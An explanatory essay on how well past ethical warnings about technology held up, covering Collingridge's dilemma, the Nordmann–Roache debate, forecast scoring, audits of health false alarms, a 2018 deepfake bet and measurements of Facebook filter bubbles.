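# How past ethical warnings about technology turned out, and what that implies for warnings about advanced AI

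## What are speculative warnings about technology, and why check how they turned out?

Ethicists, lawyers and campaigners often warn about the harms of a new technology before anyone can observe them. Willard Gaylin, a co-founder of the bioethics institute now known as the Hastings Center, published one such warning in *Harper's* magazine in September 1974. A Harvard committee had proposed criteria in 1968 for declaring patients dead once their brains stopped working, and by 1974 machines could keep their bodies breathing. Gaylin concluded that hospitals would keep large numbers of these brain-dead bodies, which he named "neomorts", on life support and use them for years as a source of organs and blood and for teaching and experiments.

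Gaylin's prediction did not come true. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, a dissertation on how bioethicists write about the future, gives the main reason: a body without a working brainstem rarely lasts long on life support. Staff have to work hard to keep its blood pressure and temperature steady, and the heart usually stops within days or weeks. Schick also doubts that hospitals would have opened such wards even if biology had allowed it, since families and staff dislike keeping a dead patient on machines for longer than they must. Yet Schick still finds the article worth reading as an argument about 1974. Even though the prediction failed, a reader repelled by a ward full of neomorts still has to ask whether the objection is to the scale or to taking organs from the newly dead at all.

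A claim like Gaylin's is a speculative warning, which is a public claim that a technology will or could cause a harm, made before there is direct evidence of that harm at scale. Such warnings are part of anticipatory ethics, the study of a technology's ethical problems before it is widely used, with the aim of steering it. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes two ways of doing this. The first is to reason from features that nearly every version of a technology will have. For example, people knew early on that any form of nuclear power would leave radioactive waste. The second is to forecast particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that carry a drug to one place in the body, and ask what problems those would bring. Forecasting identifies many more issues, but it relies on guesses that may be wrong.

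Thought experiments serve a different purpose from warnings. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, gives the example of the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and blocks gravely immoral acts. Its inventors used it to test a view about freedom, which doesn't require anyone to believe in the machine. Rueda also separates forecasting, which states that something will happen and when, from foresight, which states only that it may. This distinction matters when checking old warnings because events can prove a forecast wrong, but almost never a claim that something may happen.

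### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual case for warning early goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the technology policy scholar David Collingridge. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, which is seldom possible at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

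*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but other technologies have developed around the car, so changing it means changing them too.

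A speculative warning is an attempt to solve the early half of this dilemma by supplying knowledge of the harm while change is still easy. Collingridge thought such attempts hopeless. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that correctability costs money too, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Croy's solution is to treat prediction as a matter of degree, since forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908.

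In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) discuss an idea of Collingridge's that they think scholars have neglected. Even when nobody yet knows how a technology will behave, similar decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes. If this is right, how past warnings turned out is evidence about a new one.

### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

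In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann attacked much of this early warning as a mistake in reasoning. There was great excitement at the time over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were debating the human enhancements it might bring, such as indefinitely long lives, new senses, and minds linked to machines.

Life extension shows best how the mistake develops. Proponents start with the fair conditional claim that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. They then drop the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in the deaths it would prevent. They treat supporting the research as a duty, although nobody has shown that the treatment is possible. Nordmann found the same mistake in other arguments. One was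 that if machines could connect directly to brains, they might read thoughts, so mental privacy needs protection. Another was that if factories could assemble goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, societies must prepare for an age of abundance and reorganise their economies.

Nordmann catalogued the devices that make speculation about technology persuasive where evidence is missing. One is extending a trend line. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces recorded that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute a few years later, and projected from this that they might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another is shifting the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore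 consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as an invitation to take a possibility seriously merely because nobody could rule it out.

He added that "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that read the brain, few of them looked at deep-brain stimulation, which acts on the brain through implanted electrodes. Doctors were already using it to treat tremor and severe depression, and it could change a patient's mood instantly. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, repeated the complaint two years later, when nanoethics had its own journal and more than a hundred papers and reports. They also noticed an awkward alliance between ethicists and the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology, who were the first to call for ethical debate because a debate about a product's dangers makes the product more credible.

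Nordmann did accept the warning about global warming, on the ground that the public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and that it did not depend on a breakthrough nobody had made.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that if ethical attention is scarce, people should direct it where it protects the most value, which may not be toward current problems or the most likely ones. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports preparing for a severe enough outcome even if it will probably never happen. Rueda, who sides with Roache, compares a headache today with advanced cancer a year from now.

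Suppose one harm is certain and would do 5 units of damage, while another has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would do 10,000. The expected loss from the unlikely harm is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units, twice that from the certain one, so the unlikely harm deserves attention first. If its real chance is one in ten thousand, its expected loss drops to 1 unit and the order reverses. Roache's rule is sound in both cases, but it is useful only to someone who can tell which probability is right.

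Schick thinks Roache answered the wrong complaint. On Schick's reading, Nordmann worried less about wasted time than about the ethical debate itself leading people to expect something that is merely possible. That seems a fair account of Nordmann's emphasis, although Roache had considered this objection and set it aside as too weak to make the case on its own. Nordmann and Roache agree more than their exchange suggests. Nordmann was happy for philosophers to use improbable scenarios as long as nobody believed them, and Roache never held that likelihood was irrelevant. They disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of harm from a technology that does not yet exist. Roache's rule requires at least a rough estimate. Nordmann suspected that any sense of likelihood at that stage comes mostly from hype, some of it from the ethicists.

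Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, defends anticipation on different grounds. Urueña argues that much of it explores several possible futures, or examines what present visions of the future assume, without trying to predict what will happen, and that Nordmann's criticisms do not show such work to be unnecessary. This defence is reasonable, but it does little to support people who demand a law or a ban because they predict a particular harm.

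### A dispute short of evidence

How accurate foresight is in practice is an empirical question, but neither Nordmann nor Roache counted past forecasts to answer it. Brey writes that speculation about future technology has often been "way off the mark", but gives no tally. Schick quotes the bioethicist Paul Litton, who is somewhat more specific about the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the dangers of splicing DNA. Litton says that many of the predictions made there never came true or took longer than expected, and that very few of the scientists foresaw what the technology would lead to.

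The outcomes of Nordmann's own examples so far do not fully support either side. Patients were not communicating at the speed of speech by 2020. But in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported an implant that turned a paralysed patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that a few volunteers had only imagined saying, and tested a keyword lock to keep the device from picking up private inner speech. So the trend line that Nordmann mocked had the wrong date but roughly the right direction, and within two decades researchers were designing for the privacy problem he had thought remote. Bostrom's human-level machine intelligence by 2050 also does not look incredible in 2026. But the age of abundance from molecular manufacturing has not begun, and nobody has conquered ageing. These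 are a handful of cases that a critic picked to make a point, so they cannot show which outcome is typical.

Better evidence is scarce partly because so few people check their own forecasts. Nordmann and Rip saw little incentive for anyone to hold people to account for their claims about nanotechnology. Methods for scoring forecasts do exist. In *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, Floridi and Strait (2020) described internal prediction markets run by Google and Microsoft, in which staff bet on outcomes such as launch dates, but found no recorded case of anyone using such a market to forecast a technology's ethical effects.

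Even when researchers revise their methods, they tend not to ask whether earlier forecasts were accurate. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) revised Brey's approach after using it in TechEthos, a European Union project on climate engineering, extended reality and neurotechnology. They list four faults: foresight was optional, experts dominated, the analysis neglected differences between time horizons, and it focused on harms at the expense of benefits. They do not list a record of failed forecasts. Their new version puts uncertainty ahead of likelihood, which may well enrich discussion but will make the results harder to score for accuracy.

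Ethicists can also err by expecting a technology to move too slowly, an error that Nordmann's critique leaves out. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published a report on editing the genes of human embryos that called for careful research and broad public debate. Within months, news broke that the researcher He Jiankui had already produced two children with edited genomes. *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, a later article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by people who wrote the report, admitted that events had overtaken them.

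The debate over anticipatory ethics continues with AI, where the philosopher Seth Lazar has defended it. Checking a few well-known warnings claim by claim would make the debate easier to judge.

### Five warnings to check

Five warnings suit the purpose:

- In 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised search results and news feeds would enclose each user in a "filter bubble" of agreeable information.
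- In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, would ruin reputations, disrupt elections and let liars dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.
- In 2016 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil warned that secret scoring algorithms in hiring, lending and policing would punish poor people and minorities on a huge scale.
- From the early 1990s health lawyers such as George Annas warned that insurers, employers and others would get hold of people's genetic data and use it against them.
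- In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch warned that armies would field weapons able to choose and attack targets without human control, and that nobody would answer for the deaths.

All five warnings are old enough to compare with later events, and all make claims definite enough for evidence to count against them. Researchers have spent years measuring several of the feared effects. The warnings also met different responses, from new laws to years of inconclusive diplomacy, which gives some evidence about whether a warning can prevent the harm it describes. Some of the warnings are more speculative than others. O'Neil described systems already in use, and the uncertain part of her claim was how far the damage would spread.

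The five cases are not a random sample. All are famous, and warnings that came to nothing are less likely to stay famous, which probably makes the record look more accurate than it was. Dramatic warnings are also more likely to become famous, and they may be more likely to overshoot, which would make the record look less accurate. Nobody knows which effect is larger. All five cases concern data and software in some way, so they are closer to AI than warnings about dams or pesticides would be, but they are poor evidence about technology in general. If three of the five had come true, it would not follow that a new warning has a 60 per cent chance of coming true. The cases can show which kinds of claim held up, which failed, and what the people giving the warnings did not foresee.

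## How can an old warning be judged right or wrong?

A famous warning usually bundles several claims, which can turn out differently. Chesney and Citron warned of ruined reputations, disrupted elections and liars who dismiss genuine recordings, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide what became of each. It is fairer to take a warning apart and check the pieces, in five steps:

1. Quote the original text, because later summaries tend to sharpen a warning or soften it.
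2. Split it into what the technology will be able to do (capability), who will use it, who will suffer, how large the harm will be, by what date, and what remedy the author wants.
3. Separate "could" from "will".
4. Decide what evidence would count for or against each part before looking at what happened.
5. Give each part its own verdict.

Judging each claim in a warning separately is fairer to authors who go into detail. Suppose a warning makes five independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If a warning counts as right only when every claim comes true, about two in three such warnings will fail, even though such warnings get four out of five claims right on average. A vaguer warning that made only one of the claims would pass 80 per cent of the time.

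A warning's proposed remedy has to be judged separately from its predictions, because an author can be right about a harm and still propose a remedy that doesn't work. Judging the remedy requires checking whether anyone tried it and what changed afterwards.

In Rueda's terms, a warning that something could happen is foresight, and a warning that it will happen is a forecast. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected eleven public warnings that politicians, researchers and security experts gave before that vote. None includes a probability, and most use "could", "potentially" or "imagine". Citron said that deepfakes "could undermine the democratic process by tipping an election". Citron and Chesney made a stronger claim in their article, that well-timed fakes "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Because this prediction has no date, it can come true but can't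 be proved wrong. The security firm Nisos made a more testable prediction a year before the vote, when it wrote that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns through the 2020 election cycle.

Events can hardly refute a claim that a technology "could" cause some harm, so such a claim is judged only on whether the technology proved able to cause that harm at all. How widespread the harm later became doesn't count for or against the author. This standard is lenient toward cautious authors, since someone who wants a new law because of what "could" happen presumably thinks it fairly likely. But guessing how likely they thought it was would be worse.

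### The verdicts

Each claim gets one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: the harm occurred roughly in the form, size and time stated.
- Overstated: the harm exists, but is much smaller or slower than stated.
- Not borne out: the date has passed, or good evidence exists, and the harm did not occur.
- Averted: the harm was likely and did not occur because people acted on the warning.
- Open: the date has not come, or the evidence cannot decide.

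"Averted" should be the hardest verdict to reach. It requires evidence that the harm was coming, that people acted because of the warning, and that their action worked. Without this requirement, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that their warning had prevented the harm. But a judge who never used the verdict would misjudge self-defeating warnings, which look false afterwards because people heeded them.

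To call a warning overstated, a judge has to know how much harm the author expected, but many warnings give no number. If the author wrote only "widespread", the judge has to decide how readers at the time would have understood the word, and reasonable judges can differ.

A missed harm is a serious harm from the technology that the prominent warnings omitted or barely mentioned. It belongs in a separate category from the verdicts because there is no claim to judge. Tracing what happened after each warning will not uncover these harms, so the search also has to start from the damage the technology did.

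### A bet on a political deepfake

In June 2018, the law scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, had a bet on deepfakes, with drinks as the stakes. The question was whether, by the end of 2018, anyone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that drew more than 2 million views before someone debunked it (*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, 2018).

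Few ethical warnings are this easy to break into parts. The terms specify the victim (a political candidate), the size (2 million views before exposure) and the date. They leave open who would use the technology and propose no remedy.

On these terms "no" won, though this conclusion rests on the lack of a qualifying video, not on a public concession. In December 2018 Hwang, the sceptic, wrote in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* that the technology had not appeared in that year's midterm elections. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* also found no credible evidence of an effect. In 2019 Matt Price of the security firm ZeroFox said the company had yet to see a malicious deepfake that hid that it was a deepfake. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) mentions the wager but does not name a winner.

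The capability and the audience already existed. Earlier in 2018, BuzzFeed had released a fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports about 5 million views each on Facebook and YouTube. But Peele appears on screen and reveals that the video is fake, and Obama was not a candidate. The warning was therefore right about the capability, at least for a studio with a good impressionist, but the event it predicted did not happen.

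A warning may not come true because it helped prevent the event it predicted. Doubters gave different reasons why deepfakes had caused so little trouble. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* reports the view of Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, that people had heard so much about deepfakes that none would fool them. If so, the warnings helped prevent the harm. Hwang also thought that publicity had put people on their guard, but wrote more about the effort involved. A propagandist could get the same result from a crude Photoshop job or a false caption, without the data, computing power and expertise that a deepfake needed. For 2018, Hwang's second explanation seems stronger. The main countermeasures that Meneses describes, Facebook's and Twitter's rules on deceptive synthetic media and a Californian law on election deepfakes, date from 2019 and 2020. They came too late to stop anyone in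 2018, so "not borne out" describes the warnings about that year better than "averted".

The bet leaves most of the wider warning untested. It was decided by views rather than harm. Crootof would have won if 3 million people had watched a fake and none had changed their minds, but a clip that swung a close local race with 20,000 views would not have counted. Neither would a fake so good that nobody ever exposed it, although that is the kind most worth fearing. The bet also excluded videos altered without AI, such as the sped-up clip the White House shared in November 2018 that made a CNN reporter, Jim Acosta, seem to assault an intern.

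The bet also didn't cover people who were not running for office, although most deepfakes at the time were pornographic. It left out what Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend", the chance for a guilty person to dismiss real evidence as a high-tech fake. Hwang (2020) lists this among the possible harms in *Deepfakes*, a report for a NATO research centre. A liar could benefit from it even if nobody made a deepfake. The bet had a six-month deadline, so it settled nothing about later elections. Crootof's loss is therefore good evidence on one narrow claim but very weak evidence on whether Chesney and Citron were right.

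### Scoring forecasts that come with a number

A bet at even stakes hides how confident each side was. Taking "yes" shows only that someone put the chance above a half. If forecasters state a probability, the Brier score can measure how far off they were. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no events it is

score = (p − o)²

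where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose in June 2018 one person gave the winning deepfake a 30 per cent chance and another gave it 90 per cent. It never appeared, so the cautious forecaster scores 0.3² = 0.09 and the confident one 0.9² = 0.81. Either score alone is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten. Forecasters should be judged by their average score over many questions.

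The formula also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30 per cent and says so, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 90 per cent to get attention raises it to 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, nearly tripling the expected penalty. Campaigners who exaggerate face no such penalty and may gain publicity.

Most ethical warnings cannot be scored this way. They rarely include a probability or a deadline, and the harms they describe, such as a loss of trust, build up gradually. Many also apply only if nobody acts. If a warning says "Unless Congress passes a law, this will happen" and Congress passes the law, a scorer should drop the warning from the tally rather than count it as a miss.

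Supplying the missing numbers afterwards does not help, because the score would depend more on the judge's reading than on the author's foresight. If a judge reads "could" as 10 per cent and the harm fails to appear, the author scores an excellent 0.01. If the judge reads it as 60 per cent, the author scores 0.36, which is worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would score. Verdicts in words are cruder, but they don't imply a precision that the warnings lack.

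### Mazur's 31 health alarms

Systematic checks of old warnings are rare, but at least two exist for health and the environment. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University carried out one. The abstract of Mazur's grant, on Grantome, describes a plan to use more than 40 case studies of public warnings from 1947 to 1973, judge with hindsight which were valid, and look for features that distinguished the valid ones.

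The resulting book, *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), covers 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, all from a 1977 collection by Edward Lawless. According to a review of the same title in *Resources*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 false. Old cases were useful for this because opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote. That is a reason to be cautious in judging warnings about deepfakes or autonomous weapons, because those warnings are more recent than Lawless's cases were when Mazur went back to them.

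Mazur found that true and false warnings usually looked different from the start. A warning was more often true when the news story came from a report of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group. It was also more often true when the news was not already full of other health scares.

Warnings that sources or journalists hyped were no more or less likely to be valid than warnings that got routine coverage. This is some evidence against dismissing a warning because it is hyped, but it isn't strong. If the 31 cases split about evenly between hyped and routine, each group had only about 15, and a difference of 20 percentage points between them could be due to chance.

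Mazur's two hallmarks also fail on a famous case, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about DDT and other pesticides. Carson was a writer with some scientific training, not a research scientist at an institution. Her readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. The book looked like a false alarm on both hallmarks, but the harm to wildlife was real.

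None of the five warnings about data and software began as a routine research report. Mazur's first hallmark would therefore count against all of them, but it deserves little weight here because it comes from warnings about health hazards. Researchers can feed a chemical to rats before millions of people eat it, but no laboratory experiment in 2018 could have shown what deepfakes would do to elections.

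### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

The other audit starts with alleged false alarms. Critics of precaution often say that governments regulate imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner checked the examples these critics give. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged cases. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's.

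Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passed two tests. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, such as with a ban, a label or a restriction. Ordering more research did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from a climate science scale, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. For evidence, they relied first on international expert panels, then on national agencies, and read the journals themselves only where neither had reported.

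Four of the 88 cases passed. The table gives the count in each category, from their list of verdicts.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | The hazard exists and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Someone raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | 13% | MMR vaccine and autism |
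| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | Critics dismissed one danger and ignored another | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger would increase another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

The accepted cases have little in common. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but the mechanism later appeared irrelevant to humans. American regulators held back food irradiation for years after expert bodies had found it safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to ruin the harvest, but the disease was mild when it returned.

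The most damaging mistake was the warning of a swine flu pandemic that never came. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was appearing more often among them. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths.

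Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation used many bad examples. But they count the 32 undecided cases as "mistaken false positives", even though an undecided case doesn't show that either side was mistaken. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Many food scientists, for instance, would be surprised that they list monosodium glutamate as a real risk.

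A single label for the acid rain warnings can hide differences in how accurate they were. A large American research programme reported in 1996 that acid deposition had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but that most forests showed no known harm. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this a real risk. If the claims were judged separately, a warning about mountain spruce would be correct, while a warning that American forests in general were dying would be overstated.

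### Why neither audit gives a false-alarm rate

The share of false warnings is 42 per cent (13 of 31) in Mazur's figures and appears to be 5 per cent (4 of 88) in Hansen and Tickner's. Neither percentage is the chance that a new warning is false.

Mazur's cases all come from warnings that had grown into public controversies, so they exclude alarms that faded within a week and hazards that everyone accepted at once and dealt with quietly. All the cases concern health and are more than fifty years old.

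The 88 cases are even less representative of warnings in general, since each was listed only because somebody had called it a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner agreed in four of the 88 cases, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general are false. Such an estimate would require a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out, and nobody seems to have one.

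The number of false warnings a study finds depends on its definition as much as on its sample. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the warning about it was not borne out, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because of that warning. Hansen and Tickner leave it out of their four cases because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of regulation, but anyone counting false warnings would include it.

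The two audits share some cases but judge them differently, and the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about criteria. Mazur asked whether the warning was valid, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether a government had acted on it and scientists had then cleared the product. Hansen and Tickner's list credits seven of its cases to Mazur, and they accept none of the seven as false alarms. They rejected Chemical Mace and laundry detergents because nobody had regulated the products, and they counted mercury in fish as a real risk. The cranberry scare of 1959 is a false alarm in *Resources* and undecided in Hansen and Tickner. If all seven cases are among Mazur's thirteen false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's stricter test would leave at most six of the thirteen.

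### How accurate are forecasts of technology?

Research on technology forecasting covers more predictions, but few are about harm. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

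Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasts from many sources in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). Of the nine features they tested, only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters expected technologies too late about as often as too early, contrary to the common belief that they are always too hasty. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers more accurate than most.

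These results support treating capability and date as separate claims. They also give some reason to take warnings about what software will be able to do seriously. They provide much less evidence about who will use it, whom it will hurt and how badly, because those outcomes depend on laws, prices and habits as well as engineering. In the case of the bet, the technique worked in 2018, but propagandists still had little reason to use it.

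Even the accuracy figures are less reliable than they seem. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed such studies and found that they support few firm conclusions. Old long-range forecasts were often too vague to check, seldom came with probabilities, and offered no simple baseline for comparison. Scorers have to interpret them first, and a generous scorer will count more of them as correct than a strict one.

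### Hindsight and harms that nobody measured

Knowing the outcome changes how people read an old text. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. He then asked the students to estimate how likely each ending had been, as if they did not know the result. Students who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than students who had been told none did, even when it was false.

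A judge of old warnings is in the same position as those students. Once the outcome is known, a vague warning starts to look like prophecy if the harm happened, and a sensible one starts to look hysterical if it didn't. Choosing the quotation and the test in advance partly guards against this. Treating reassurances the same way also helps. In 2024, months before the American election, the Daily Beast wrote that academics who had doubted the alarm over deepfakes "now appear prescient". Hwang's 2018 essay mixes a checkable bet, that deepfakes will make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections, with the uncheckable claim that they may never pose a significant threat.

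In hindsight, people can also mistake a wrong prediction for a foolish one. Hansen and Tickner argue that the swine flu decision was defensible given what scientists knew in 1976, because a pandemic might have killed millions. Others may judge the decision more harshly, since British researchers had infected six volunteers with the virus and produced only minor symptoms in four of them, and officials never properly debated a proposal to stockpile the vaccine and wait. Whether or not the decision was reasonable, the verdict on the prediction is "not borne out".

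Some harms go unrecorded, which can make a warning seem less justified than it was. People rejected by a hiring program usually never learn why, and a victim of fake pornography may tell nobody. Hansen and Tickner complain that people mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. They give the example of mobile phones, where most studies had followed users for less than ten years even though some cancers take longer to develop. A warning should therefore be judged "not borne out" only if someone has looked for the harm with a method that could have found it. Otherwise the claim remains open.

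## Did personalised feeds shut people inside filter bubbles?

People first described personalised news as something to look forward to. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined software that would go through the day's news and assemble a newspaper for one reader, "The Daily Me" (Elon University's database of early internet predictions reproduces the passage). He thought people would also want "The Daily Us", a Sunday paper full of things they never knew interested them. Readers could turn personalisation up or down with a knob and move the political slant left or right with a slider.

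The law professor Cass Sunstein saw a danger in the same invention. *Republic.com* (Sunstein, 2001) asked whether democracy would suffer once people read only the opinions they already held. Sunstein's essay *Democracy and the Internet*, from the same year, argues that citizens of a diverse society need to come across topics and views they did not choose, and to share some experiences. General newspapers and the evening news supplied both. Without them, Sunstein argued, like-minded people would talk mostly to each other and drift towards extremes. The argument relied on group polarisation, a well-replicated finding in social psychology. After a discussion, a group tends to end up further in the direction it already leaned, because its members hear mostly arguments for one side and want each other's approval.

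It is hard to tell how firmly Sunstein meant this. In *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book, Powe (2003) reports Sunstein's claim that he had only ever said this could happen, and notes that the paperback's afterword calls the internet good for democracy on balance. But Sunstein also wrote, more firmly, that if groups design their own media, "the consequence will be further balkanization". The media historian Michael Schudson replied at the time that people also share experiences in everyday life, outside the media. In *Shaking Hands*, he wrote that the concern was "not misplaced but it is exaggerated".

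Sunstein had worried about people choosing their own filters. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) instead blamed companies, which chose for people by guessing from their clicks and did not let them see what was left out. Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. He also noticed that conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals.

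People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably, but the terms make different claims. People in an echo chamber choose like-minded company, whereas a filter bubble forms when an algorithm hides opposing views from people who did not ask it to. The difference matters in practice because changing the algorithm will do little for someone whose friends all agree with them.

The media scholar Axel Bruns, in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), complained that neither Sunstein nor Pariser had defined the problem precisely enough to test it. He also argued that committed partisans usually know the other side's views quite well and often seek them out to attack them. If so, the problem is how people react to their opponents, and more contact with them may not help.

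In both warnings, personalisation narrows what people see, narrower exposure polarises their opinions, and polarised opinion damages democracy. Personalisation did arrive. By 2023 the algorithmic feed was the default on X, formerly Twitter, and 76 per cent of the American users in one large experiment were using it. Users mostly did not get Negroponte's knob, and the platforms kept control of the settings. The claims about narrower exposure, polarisation and damage to democracy need more evidence.

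### Does the algorithm hide opposing views?

Eytan Bakshy and two colleagues at Facebook published the first big measurement in *Science* in 2015. They followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and measured how much of the hard news in their feeds was "cross-cutting", meaning that it came from the other political side. If liberals' friends had been chosen at random, about 45 per cent of the news reaching them would have been cross-cutting. Among the news their actual friends shared, the figure was 24 per cent. Facebook's ranking then made liberals about 8 per cent less likely to see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one, which reduced the share from 24 per cent to roughly 22. For conservatives, the share would have been 40 per cent with random friends and was 35 per cent with their actual friends, and ranking made them 5 per cent less likely to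 see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one.

Ranking did filter in the direction Pariser said, but it affected liberals far less than having liberal friends did. Critics pointed out that the researchers worked for Facebook and that few users state their politics on their profiles, and those who do may well be unusual.

Five years later, a partnership between Meta, Facebook's owner, and outside academics analysed data on all of the site's active adult users in America, 231 million people a month (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). The median user got 50.4 per cent of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from those with opposing politics. For 20.6 per cent of users, nearly 48 million people, more than three quarters of what they saw came from like-minded sources. Political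 content made up only about 7 per cent of the median user's feed, and news about the same.

These figures don't separate the algorithm's work from the user's. A second Meta experiment does, because it replaced the algorithm for some users with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the resulting shares:

| Share of posts on Facebook | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
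|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

Switching off the algorithm slightly reduced the share of posts from political opponents, whereas that share should have risen if the algorithm had been hiding them. With or without the algorithm, like-minded posts outnumbered posts from opponents by about 2.6 to 1. The algorithm instead reduced the share of posts from people and pages with no strong leaning.

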